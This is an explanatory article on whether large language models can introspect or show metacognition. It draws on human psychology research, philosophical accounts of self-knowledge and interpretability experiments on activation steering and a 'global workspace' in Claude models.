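# Introspection, metacognition and reflective reasoning in AI systems, and their dependence on working memory

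## How a language model produces an answer, and what psychology means by metacognition

Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own cognitive processes, such as noticing that a sum looks wrong and rechecking it. Introspection is narrower and means reporting one's own internal state through a causal route from that state, rather than inferring it from outward evidence as a stranger would. Psychologists and philosophers developed both ideas to describe people. Since about 2023, a growing number of computer scientists have applied them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models readily state how sure they are of an answer and how they reached it, but it is not yet known whether such statements draw on anything inside the model. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of this research, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) say it is unclear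 whether the models have metacognition or mimic it. This question is about function, and most of the research takes no position on the separate question of whether a model experiences anything.

### From a question to an answer

A language model is a program that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. These pieces, called tokens, are short words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A model's tokenizer might split the question "Who wrote Middlemarch?" into "Who", "wrote", "Middle", "march" and "?". The chat software then adds a marker to show where the model's turn begins.

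The model replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. In GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, each vector has 12,288 of them. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 96 in GPT-3. Each layer reads the vector at every position, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. If x is the vector at one position as it enters a layer, the layer typically does two additions:

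x′ = x + attention(x, earlier positions)

x″ = x′ + feedforward(x′)

The network's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. They change with the input, whereas the weights, the numbers that define the layers, stay the same.

Attention moves information between positions. For each position, the layer computes three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions. In the example, the vector at "march" starts as the vector for an ordinary English word. Attention brings in information from "Middle", and later layers can then add what the model's learned weights encode about the novel, including its author. Information flows only forwards through the text, so "march" never affects the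 vector at "Middle".

At the top of the stack the model converts the vector at the last position into a score z for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

T is the temperature, a setting that concentrates the probability on the top candidates when it is low and spreads it out when it is high. Here "George" might get 90 per cent, and "Mary" a few per cent because George Eliot's real name was Mary Ann Evans. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

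The software now samples one token, drawing it according to the probabilities. Suppose it draws "George". It appends the word to the text and runs the network again. "Orwell" or "Washington" could follow "George" as well as "Eliot" could, but the network also attends to the earlier positions, which make "Eliot" the likely continuation. Once the software has added "Eliot", the next pass produces a full stop, and the one after that produces an end marker, which completes the answer.

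After the first pass, the only new input to the model's first layer on each pass is the token it just sampled. Attention can still read the keys and values that each layer computed for earlier positions, so something the model computed at the question mark can affect a word it writes much later, even if nothing in the output mentions it. The text that attention can reach, including the model's own earlier output, is called the context window. Many models use it to write out a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning that comes before the answer.

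The weights come from training, which has two phases. In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text, mostly written by people, and adjust the weights to reduce the average of −log p(next token), a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the token that follows. The resulting model can continue any kind of text. Given "Who wrote Middlemarch?" it might well produce another quiz question. In post-training, developers train it further on example conversations, and by reinforcement learning on ratings or on answers that a program can check. This leads the model to answer the question in the first-person voice of an assistant, and also shapes what the assistant says about itself.

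### Metacognition and working memory in people

The developmental psychologist John Flavell introduced the term "metamemory" in 1971 and widened it to "metacognition" later that decade. He meant both what people know about their own thinking and how they use that knowledge. This includes ordinary events, such as a child noticing that one list is harder to learn than another, or feeling that a claim needs a second look before she accepts it.

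Most researchers have adopted the account of metacognition that Nelson and Narens (1990) gave in *Metamemory*. It divides cognition into an object-level, where remembering or calculating happens, and a meta-level, which contains a simplified model of the object-level. Monitoring carries information up from the object-level and updates that model. Control runs downwards, and through it the meta-level starts, continues, changes or stops an activity. The object-level has no model of the meta-level. Each flow can also occur without the other. A system may have good information about itself but no way to act on it, and control alone provides no information about whether the action worked.

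Nelson and Narens use the running example of a student revising for an examination. She decides how well she needs to know the material, estimates which items will be hard, studies one, and moves on when she judges that she has learned it well enough to meet her target. Nelson and Narens distinguish several kinds of judgement in this process: how easy an item will be to learn, whether she will still remember in the test an item she can recall now, and whether an answer she cannot recall is still in her memory (the "feeling of knowing"). These judgements do not correlate highly with one another, which counts against treating self-knowledge as a single ability. They are also fallible. In one experiment they describe, college students studied each item until they were sure they would recall it, but then recalled 49 per cent of the items.

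Part of the explanation may lie in working memory, the limited store in which people briefly hold and manipulate information for the task at hand. The British psychologists Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch introduced this form of the concept in 1974. They proposed replacing a single short-term store with a system that had one component for speech-like material, another for visual and spatial material, and a central executive that directs attention between them. They had asked people to reason about sentences while holding digits in mind. A load of six digits slowed the reasoning without severely disrupting it, which suggested that the two tasks did not both rely on one small store. Estimates of capacity depend on the method. George Miller estimated about seven items, give or take two, in 1956, while Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 for about four chunks when people cannot rehearse or regroup the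 material.

Nelson and Narens adopt the view that monitoring takes place in working memory. To assess something in long-term memory, a person first copies it into working memory and inspects the copy. A student who judges an item just after studying it may therefore be inspecting a fresh trace that will be gone by the exam. Nelson and Narens report preliminary results in which a short delay before the judgement made it more accurate. People can also be misled when they reason in a hurry, because the ease with which they produce a response creates an illusion that it is correct, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition* entry.

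Papers on language models often use "metacognition" more loosely, to mean that a model reviews and revises its output. Liu and colleagues point out that this only partly matches the psychological concept. A model can improve a draft by processing the words in it, as an editor could with someone else's draft, so the improvement doesn't show whether the model monitored its own internal states.

### How well people explain their own choices

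Judging introspection in machines requires a human baseline, and people are worse at introspection than most expect. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the classic case against introspection, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. In their view, people who are asked why they did something answer from a theory about what would plausibly cause such behaviour.

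In one demonstration, Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair over the left-most by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it.

In another experiment, eighty-one students memorised a list of word pairs that included "ocean–moon", and later had to name, among other things, a detergent. Across eight such cues, memorising the pairs doubled the share of students who gave the expected word ("Tide", in this case) from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never cited them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

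Nisbett and Nancy Bellows had women read a job applicant's file and rate her on four qualities. The experimenters varied five details, such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee during her interview, and asked each reader how the details had affected her ratings. Other women, the outsiders, never saw the file and guessed how such details would affect a person's ratings. The readers' reports and the outsiders' guesses agreed closely, with correlations between .77 and .99. For ratings of intelligence, where people share a good theory of what ought to count, the readers' reports correlated .94 with the true effects and the outsiders' guesses .98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' correlations were −.31, .14 and .11, and the outsiders did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even a highly accurate self-report is no evidence of introspection if an observer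 with a general description of the situation can match it.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged weaknesses in their evidence. The position of the stockings may have been one of several causes, in which case shoppers who cited another were not entirely wrong, and some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. Nisbett and Wilson had also chosen situations in which they expected people to err, although their own predictions of what would matter were no more accurate than their subjects' reports. Critics added that they never properly defined the "processes" that people supposedly can't access, and a reanalysis of the job-applicant data was claimed to show signs of access. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people have a good deal of private knowledge about what they are attending to, sensing and planning. They questioned whether people know how one mental event produced another.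 For example, most people can give their mother's maiden name at once but can't say how they recalled it.

Group averages don't show which individuals are mistaken. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) avoided this problem in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. An experimenter showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. On some trials, he then handed over the chosen picture and asked for reasons. On three trials, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected picture instead.

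Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13 per cent. They caught no more than 27 per cent even when they had unlimited time to choose and the two faces were dissimilar. Counting every later sign of detection, including remarks in the interview afterwards, the total for the whole experiment was at most 26 per cent. The researchers call the effect choice blindness.

Raters who did not know which trials were which found the reasons people gave for swapped faces as confident, detailed and emotional as the reasons for real choices. Some reasons cited features that only the wrong face had. These are clear cases of confabulation, a plausible account of one's own processing that does not come from access to it. A few reasons fitted only the original face, such as praise for a smile when the person was holding a picture of someone solemn, so some trace of the real choice evidently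 survived in those people. Johansson and colleagues describe a radical reading, in which the similarity between the two sets of reasons also casts doubt on the reasons people give for real choices.

Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that the interviews ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the swaps but were too polite to say so. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* describes later studies in which the effect persisted after experimenters took attention, engagement and social pressure into account. The effect also doesn't seem to be limited to faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) repeated the trick with jam and tea. Tasters detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the swap was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

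Self-reports still have some value. Nelson and Narens compare introspection to a telescope, an instrument whose distortions researchers can measure. They add that even a distorted self-report matters if the person acts on it.

### Why fluent self-description proves little

Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people draw on explanations that their culture supplies. A language model can draw on its pretraining text, which includes novels, diaries, interviews and forum posts in which people describe doubting, remembering, changing their minds and suddenly seeing the answer. A model that has learned to predict such text can produce it, and would do so whether or not the words matched anything in its activations.

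Suppose a user follows the question about Middlemarch by asking, "How did you come up with that?" The model may reply that it recognised the title, recalled that the book was a Victorian novel and connected it with George Eliot. That is a good description of how a well-read person might answer, but the model could give the same reply if the network had gone straight from the title to the author. Post-training can also shape such replies, because developers can reward a model for claiming an inner life, denying one or hedging. A modest disclaimer about the limits of introspection is therefore no better evidence than a vivid report, and the training text contains many examples of both.

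Nearly everyone agrees that people have some access to their own sensations and plans, even when they explain their choices badly. For a language model, even that much access has to be demonstrated. The architecture does not rule it out, because while the model writes its explanation, attention can still reach the keys and values from the positions where it worked out the answer. The earlier state can therefore affect the later report, but we can't tell whether it does from how fluent the report is. To find out, researchers have to establish the internal state by some other means, or change it themselves, and check whether the report changes with it.

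## What a self-report must satisfy to count as introspection

Researchers disagree about what introspection requires beyond a causal link between an internal state and the report of it. Some accept any accurate report that the state helped to cause. Others also require that the link run inside the model, that no outside observer be able to report the state as accurately, or that the model represent its own state.

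In one case, a language model writes a sentence, rereads it and correctly says that its sampling temperature is high. The chat software applies the temperature to the scores from the last layer, so the setting itself never enters the network. The only trace of it that can reach the model is in the tokens the software has sampled.

The other case is a rule, built into a model, that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the norm of an activation vector passes a threshold. The norm is the vector's length, ‖h‖ = √(h₁² + h₂² + …). If a researcher alters the vector h by adding α times another vector v, the new norm is given by

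‖h + αv‖² = ‖h‖² + 2α(h·v) + α²‖v‖²

The term h·v is positive when the two vectors point in broadly the same direction and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. A large enough addition always lengthens the vector, so the rule can reliably detect large alterations, even though it only compares two numbers.

### A causal link between state and report

Comșa and Shanahan (2025) give the most permissive definition in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state to the report. They use "internal" rather than "mental" so that the definition doesn't imply consciousness.

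Some fluent reports fail even this test. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process, it described brainstorming, picturing the savanna and reading the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. A charitable reader could match parts of the account to real processes, such as the influence of the opening rhymes on later lines. But Comșa and Shanahan thought it far more plausible that the model was imitating how people describe writing.

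Comșa and Shanahan did accept the temperature case as introspection. Gemini 1.0 Pro usually denied having a temperature when asked to estimate it, so they had the model write a short sentence about elephants and judge the temperature from that. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "low". At a high setting, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high". The temperature affected the style of the sentence, and the model reasoned from that style to its answer. They offered these as illustrations and did not measure how often the model was right.

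The threshold rule also passes, provided that the alteration is what increased the vector's norm. If the norm rises for another reason, the report is false.

### An advantage over outside observers

Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. She can now say correctly whether she has a fever, and her body temperature caused the reading, but few people would call this introspection. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, use this example to argue that the causal definition is too weak. In their view, introspection must give a system information about its internal states more reliably than any process of equal or lower computational cost that is available to a third party without special knowledge of the situation. If R is reliability and C is computational cost, the model's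 process M must satisfy

R(M) > R(P) for every third-party process P with C(P) ≤ C(M)

The process can still produce errors. The resources it uses are measured by the amount of computation, so a model gains no advantage just because it runs on better hardware.

Song and colleagues tested the temperature case on four models available in mid-2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked the models to write a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft) at temperatures from 0 to 2. Some prompts asked for a factual sentence, some for a "crazy" one, and some didn't specify. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, regardless of the actual setting.

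In a further experiment, Song and colleagues kept only the sentences written at clearly low or high temperatures. They compared each model's judgement of its own temperature with other models' judgements from the same prompt and sentence. Neither set of judgements was better than chance, and the models had no advantage in judging themselves. This also weakens the case for introspection on Comșa and Shanahan's terms, because a causal link that one adjective in the prompt can override will seldom produce accurate reports. Song and colleagues leave open the possibility that larger or better models might succeed.

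A model might do better by comparing the tokens in its output with the probabilities it had assigned to them, since attention gives it access to what it computed before the software drew each token. A run of improbable tokens would point to a high temperature even in a sentence that was supposed to be crazy. An outsider with only the text would have to run a model to get those probabilities. Nothing in the results suggests that the four models made this comparison.

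It is also not enough for a model to predict itself better than one other model can. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) points out that this advantage may arise simply because the two models had different training.

Whether the threshold rule passes depends on what the outsider can see. An outsider who sees only the model's inputs and outputs can't tell that a researcher altered an activation, so the rule has an advantage. It loses that advantage if the outsider has the activations, because they can then calculate the same norm with the same amount of computation. Song and colleagues add that their definition could be amended to exclude very low-level states, such as the value of a single neuron, and this might also exclude a norm.

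### Lindsey's four criteria

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic sets out a more detailed test that requires accuracy, grounding, internality and metacognitive representation.

A self-report is accurate if it is true, and grounded if it depends causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. A model's description of itself as "a transformer-based language model" is accurate, but it is ungrounded if the model learned the phrase in training and did not inspect its architecture.

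Internality means that the causal link does not pass through the model's own sampled output. A model might infer from its strange earlier replies that a user has bypassed its safety training, or infer that it is preoccupied with a topic because it keeps mentioning it. Lindsey considers such inferences useful but does not count them as introspective awareness. The temperature report also fails this condition, because the model can learn about the setting only from tokens it has already produced.

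Metacognitive representation is the hardest criterion to test. Suppose researchers ask a model what it is thinking about while they stimulate neurons that push it to say "love". It may start its answer with "I am thinking about" and then produce "love" because the stimulation has made that word the most likely. The sentence is accurate, grounded and internal, but the model need not have registered anything about its own state before finishing the sentence. Lindsey therefore requires the report to derive from an internal representation of the state itself, such as "a thought about love".

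Lindsey acknowledges that the paper does not demonstrate metacognitive representations directly. Instead, Lindsey gathers indirect evidence by asking models whether they notice an unexpected thought. An urge to say "love" does not by itself produce the answer "yes", so Lindsey infers that the model must have registered something about its state, if only that it was unusual. The threshold rule shows a gap in this inference. It meets the accuracy, grounding and internality criteria, and could give the right yes-or-no answer just by checking whether a number exceeds a limit. Whether that number amounts to a metacognitive representation is the point in dispute.

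Lindsey also restricts introspection to a model's current internal states, and prefers the term "self-modelling" for a model's predictions of how it would answer a hypothetical question. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) instead defines introspection as latent reasoning over a model's own policy, meaning how it is disposed to respond. Philosophical usage is closer to Lindsey's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), philosophers generally limit the term to current or very recent mental states, and do not believe people can introspect their character traits in the same way.

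### Using a state and representing it

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) introduce the threshold rule in *Can LLMs Introspect?* to argue that accurate reports are not enough for introspection. They set two necessary conditions. Privileged access requires that the report depend on internal states in a way that the input alone cannot explain. Second-order computation requires that the report come from a representation of another of the model's representations.

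Researchers can easily credit a model with privileged access it doesn't have. Li Ji-An and colleagues labelled sentences according to a model's activations, and the model learned to predict the labels from examples. Singh and colleagues later trained simple classifiers on the token vectors that enter the first layer, before the network has processed them. These classifiers predicted one set of labels as well as the model did, or better. The model could therefore have learned to predict these labels from patterns in the sentences, without monitoring its activations.

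Second-order computation requires more than using an internal state, because every layer of a language model does that. A model that classifies a film review as positive computes the answer from its activations, but nobody calls this introspection. Singh and colleagues compare the difference to the one between ordinary and reflective programs. An ordinary program uses the values in memory, for instance to add a price to a total. A reflective program can also obtain a description of those values, such as which variables it holds and their types, and act on it.

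The threshold rule has privileged access because it responds to something absent from the input, but in this comparison it is an ordinary program. Singh and colleagues liken such a detector to a bimetallic strip, which bends as the temperature changes. Calling the strip a representation of temperature adds little to saying that it bends, unless a larger system uses it to stand for the temperature. The model's temperature report fails both conditions because the evidence is in text that anyone can read, and the model reasons about that text rather than about one of its own representations.

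Singh and colleagues suggest three kinds of evidence for a real monitor. A representation of "my processing is abnormal" should respond to several sorts of abnormality, not only to long vectors. Other processes in the model should use this representation as information about the model's processing, for example to hedge an answer. The representation should also be separable from the cue that normally triggers it. The threshold rule would fail this last test if a researcher chose v so that 2α(h·v) + α²‖v‖² = 0. The activations would then change but their norm would not, so the rule would print nothing.

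Some real detectors are more selective than the rule. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that three models could often locate a concept inserted into their activations, but did worse than chance at locating a random vector of the same size, so the size of the disturbance can't explain their success. Zou and colleagues also reject the contrast between anomaly detection and introspection. Following Lindsey's criteria, they count detecting an internal change as introspective if the report meets the tests of grounding and internality and does more than put the change straight into words.

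More data may not settle this disagreement. Singh and colleagues concede that they have no direct test for second-order computation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another.

### Philosophical accounts of self-knowledge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) distinguishes two claims within the idea of privileged access: that self-knowledge is especially secure, and that people acquire it by a method nobody else can use on them. Song and colleagues' definition is mainly about security, since it compares reliability, while Lindsey's internality criterion is about method.

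David Armstrong and William Lycan defended inner-sense accounts, on which the mind scans its own states somewhat as the eyes scan a room. David Rosenthal's account replaces this scanning with a higher-order thought, a thought that one is in a certain state. Singh and colleagues classify both as views that require second-order representations. The threshold rule is more like an inner sense, because it detects a state that already exists. It has nothing like a higher-order thought, since only the printed sentence, which a programmer wrote, mentions activations.

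Peter Carruthers argues that people learn about their own beliefs and desires through the same interpretive processes they apply to other people. He makes an exception for inner speech and mental images, to which he thinks people have more direct access. Developmental evidence from the psychologist Alison Gopnik gives some support to this kind of view. She found that children who have just been tricked cannot attribute the false belief to themselves at a younger age than they can attribute one to somebody else. The temperature report fits Carruthers's account well, because the language model interprets its own sentence as it would anyone's. But many philosophers would call the result self-knowledge without introspection, because they reserve "introspection" for a process that reveals only one's own mind.

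Transparency accounts hold that we learn about our own minds by attending to the world, rather than by looking inward as inner-sense accounts claim. Gareth Evans observed that if someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider the state of the world, not your mind. Alex Byrne has developed this observation into a general account. *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (2011) illustrates the puzzle with a person who looks at a blue mug and tries to inspect her experience. She finds only the mug and its colour, yet still knows that she is having an experience.

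A language model could report beliefs in this way. Asked whether it believes that George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch*, it could work out who wrote the book and put "I believe" in front of the answer. The report might be accurate even though the model never examined a belief. Gertler (2011) objects in *Self-knowledge and the transparency of belief* that considering the question may create a new belief instead of revealing an old one, and the same could happen in a model that settles on an answer only when asked. The method doesn't extend to either test case. A temperature setting and a vector's norm are not opinions about the world, so the model can't report them by considering a question about the world.

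The same report can therefore pass on one account and fail on another:

| Account | "My temperature is high" | "My activations were altered" |
|---|---|---|
| Comșa and Shanahan | Passes when accurate | Passes when accurate |
| Song and colleagues | Fails, as outsiders do equally well | Passes if outsiders lack the activations |
| Lindsey | Fails on internality | Metacognitive representation in dispute |
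| Singh and colleagues | Fails both conditions | Has privileged access, but no sign of second-order computation |
| Inner sense | Fails | Detects a state, but may not represent it |
| Higher-order thought | Fails, as it rests on explicit inference | Fails |
| Carruthers | Passes as self-knowledge | Fails, as it involves no interpretation |
| Transparency | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The best argument for a weak definition is that a strict one might exclude much human self-report. Nisbett and Wilson's subjects explained their choices by inference, and Carruthers argues that people learn about their own beliefs the same way. Inference can also be useful. Comșa and Shanahan suggest that a model could generate several answers to a question, check how well they agree and report its uncertainty accordingly. Anyone with access to the model could do the same, but that would not make the report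 less accurate.

The best argument for a strong definition is based on what introspection is for. Song and colleagues point out that if a model learns about itself only from evidence that outsiders share, asking it is no different in practice from using an external evaluator. A report with privileged access could reveal things that are otherwise difficult or impossible to find out, such as whether the model's stated reasons are its real ones. This argument supports requiring privileged access and Lindsey's internality. It gives less support to requiring second-order representation, because a simple detector can also provide information that outsiders lack.

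### What a full metacognitive system would need

Full metacognition includes control as well as monitoring, and would need five components:

- A state to monitor. When a model answers the question about *Middlemarch*, this might be a pattern of activations in which two authors are close competitors.
- A signal about that state, for example a value that rises as the competition gets closer. The threshold rule has a crude signal of this kind.
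- A place to hold the signal until something can use it. Later layers can read it from the residual stream, and later tokens can reach it through attention or in the text that the model has written.
- A route to report, so that a change in the signal changes what the model says about itself. Both test cases have one, although for the temperature it runs through the sampled text.
- A route to action, so that the signal also leads the model to recheck the answer, look it up or decline to give one. The threshold rule has no such route, because the model carries on as before once the rule has printed its message.

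## Working memory inside a single forward pass

A language model can complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8" in a single forward pass. The obvious method is to identify the animal as a spider and then recall how many legs spiders have, but the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. If the model uses this method, the residual stream must hold the intermediate result while later layers work on it. People hold such results in working memory, and a comparable store in a model would keep them in a form that many different computations can use.

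### Global workspace theory

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988 to explain why people have conscious access to only a small part of what their brains do. On this theory, specialised systems for functions such as vision, language and movement work in parallel and largely in isolation. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all these systems. The person can then talk about it, reason with it and act on it.

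The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, working with Jean-Pierre Changeux, developed a version in which neurons with long-range connections broadcast the information. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe two signatures of the workspace in people. Its capacity is small, so attending to one thing can delay or prevent awareness of another. Information also enters it abruptly. About 250 milliseconds after a stimulus, brain activity either spreads widely and sustains itself, which they call ignition, or quickly dies away.

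In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for a similar structure in the company's Claude models. Because people can usually put consciously accessible information into words, the team searched for internal representations that a model was ready to put into words, then tested whether these had the other properties of a workspace. Unless otherwise stated, their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

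### The Jacobian lens

Suppose a researcher makes a tiny change to h, the vector at one position partway up the stack of layers. The change passes through the remaining layers and slightly alters the final vectors at that position and later ones. For a small enough change, the relationship is linear, and a matrix called the Jacobian describes it. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in a final vector changes as one number in h changes.

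The Jacobian for a single text reflects how the model is using a concept in that text as well as its general readiness to mention the concept. To isolate the general readiness, Gurnee and colleagues averaged Jacobians over a thousand texts similar to pretraining data:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over texts and positions with t′ ≥ t

Here ℓ is the layer, t is the position of the altered vector, and t′ is the position where its effect appears. Because t′ can be later than t, the average covers effects on future words as well as the next one.

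This gives one matrix for each layer. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by that matrix and then apply the model's usual last steps, a normalisation and the unembedding matrix W, which turns a final vector into a score for every token:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) · h))

Softmax converts scores to probabilities, and the model also uses it for its output. The result is a ranked list of the tokens that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce now or later. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J(ℓ) and applies the unembedding directly to the middle layers. It works well in later layers but less well in earlier ones, where the network represents things differently.

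Each token in the vocabulary has a direction in the residual stream, called its J-lens vector. There are more tokens than dimensions, so combining enough of these vectors could produce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of points that can be made by adding only a few J-lens vectors, typically no more than 25, with positive coefficients. They can then split any activation into the nearest point in the J-space and a remainder. The J-space is part of the ordinary residual stream and has no layers or hardware of its own.

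### What reaches a report

In one experiment, the model had to think of a sport and then name it in a single word. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens, and the model answered "Soccer". Gurnee and colleagues then repeated the forward pass, but replaced the part of the activations along the "Soccer" vector with an equal amount of the "Rugby" vector, and the model answered "Rugby". In its summary of the research, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic points out that this edit would not have changed the answer if the J-space merely recorded a decision made elsewhere.

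The model might also represent the sport in other directions that affect its answer just as much. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues recorded the activation just before the model answered a request such as "Tell me about rugby", and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the resulting concept vector into a J-space part, which held a median of 6 to 7 per cent of its variance, and a remainder. They then scaled both parts to the same size and repeated the swaps, counting a swap as successful if the new item entered the model's five most likely answers. Swapping the J-space part succeeded in 59 per cent of trials, and swapping the remainder succeeded in 5 per cent. The remainder's success rate fell to zero when the researchers stopped later layers from writing the concept back into the J-space.

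The method partly explains this result. The lens selects directions for their effect on the model's words, so those directions are almost certain to affect its reports. It is more surprising that the rest of a concept's representation, about 93 per cent of it, has almost no effect on the reports.

Gurnee and colleagues also adapted Lindsey's injection test, in which a researcher tells a model that its activations may contain a planted thought and asks what it detects. They wrote the start of the model's reply for it, claiming that it had detected one. With nothing injected, the model's most likely continuation was "elephant". That word had already ranked high in the lens while the model was reading the question, so the answer may not be pure confabulation. When the researchers added the "lightning" vector to the activations at the question, the model named lightning instead, and it named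 the injected concept in most trials. The word did not leak into earlier parts of the reply, so the vector was not simply forcing the model to say "lightning" wherever it could.

The model's ability to report a concept when asked seems to depend on a small set of attention heads, the units that work in parallel within each attention layer. The researchers identified the 1 per cent of heads that copied J-space content most strongly and accurately between positions. Switching these off cut the rate of correct reports from 54 to 9 per cent, while switching off random heads did not reduce it. These results help to explain how a model names a concept in its activations. They don't test whether it can tell that someone put the concept there, because the reply already includes the claim to have found a thought and the model only has to name one.

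### Holding one thing in mind while writing another

The model can also keep a concept in the J-space while it writes about something else. Gurnee and colleagues told it to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while working out 3² − 2, and it wrote only the sentence. When they applied the lens partway through "crookedly", words such as "arithmetic" ranked high in lower layers, followed by "nine" and then "seven" in higher ones. In the last few layers, the rest of "crookedly" replaced them. When the model had to concentrate on citrus fruits instead, the top word in many layers was "orange".

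Without an instruction, the target concept almost never topped the list. When told to think about the concept, the model ranked it first in a substantial share of trials, and larger models did so more often. Telling the model to ignore the concept had a weaker effect in the same direction, much as people think of a white bear when told not to. But merely mentioning a concept could work almost as well as telling the model to focus on it, so some of this apparent control may only be a response to the concept appearing in the prompt. That can't explain the arithmetic result, because the prompt contained neither nine nor seven.

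A question can also determine what enters the J-space. In one comparison, the model read the same passage after one of two questions. When it had to name the next word's part of speech, "adjective" appeared in the lens at three positions in the passage. The label did not appear when the model had to predict the word itself, although it correctly supplied an adjective. The model must have been sensitive to the grammar in both cases, but it represented the grammatical label in a reportable form only when the question required it.

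### Reasoning with unspoken steps

The lens did find "spider" in the middle layers when the model completed the sentence about webs. To test whether the model used this intermediate result, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged it for "ant". They measured how much of each J-lens vector was present in the activation and swapped the two amounts. If a and b are the amounts of "spider" and "ant", and v(spider) and v(ant) are the vectors, the new activation is

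h′ = h + (b − a) · v(spider) + (a − b) · v(ant)

The swap left everything else in the activation unchanged, and the model then answered "6", the number of legs on an ant. Across 50 prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, such swaps produced the matching new answer in 70 per cent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the stack than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has computed "8". This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" vector already contains a little of "8" and that swapping it alters the answer directly.

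Gurnee and colleagues also built representations of the intermediate concepts without the lens, by averaging activations over different prompts that implied the same concept. Only 10 to 15 per cent of the variance of these representations lay in the J-space. Swapping that part changed the answer in 61 per cent of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28 per cent, or 6 per cent when the researchers held the J-space part at its normal values. This is stronger evidence for a working memory than the experiments on reports, since the definition of the lens doesn't guarantee that a model will reason with the concepts it is ready to mention.

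Longer calculations use more layers. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate values 21 and 42 rose to the top of the list in that order, and the answer, 49, reached the top only in the final layers. Each step has to happen in later layers than the step before it, so the depth of the network limits how many steps a model can carry out before it writes something down.

A workspace should also make the same content available to many computations. The same edit, replacing "France" with "China", changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across a wider set of countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when the edit was twice as strong. Swaps between countries succeeded most often and swaps between numbers least often. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or the vectors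 for number words poorly match how it represents them.

### What runs outside the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues then looked for tasks in which the model uses information without drawing on the J-space. They gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while it processed the question. In another test, the model read text with a fixed line width, and they replaced any line length in the forties with one in the sixties.

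| Task | Original response | Response after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detect a French sentence inserted into it | Yes | Yes |
| State the length of a line | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | F | S |
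| Continue the text with line breaks | Breaks near the right column | No change |

Continuing a Spanish passage requires information about the language, and breaking a line in the right place requires information about the line length. The swaps affected neither skill, but they changed the answers whenever the model had to state the information or do something less routine with it. Results were similar across eight passages for the language tasks and eleven for the line-length tasks. When the model was only continuing the text, the lens found "Spanish" but no line length, so information can be in the J-space without the current task depending on it.

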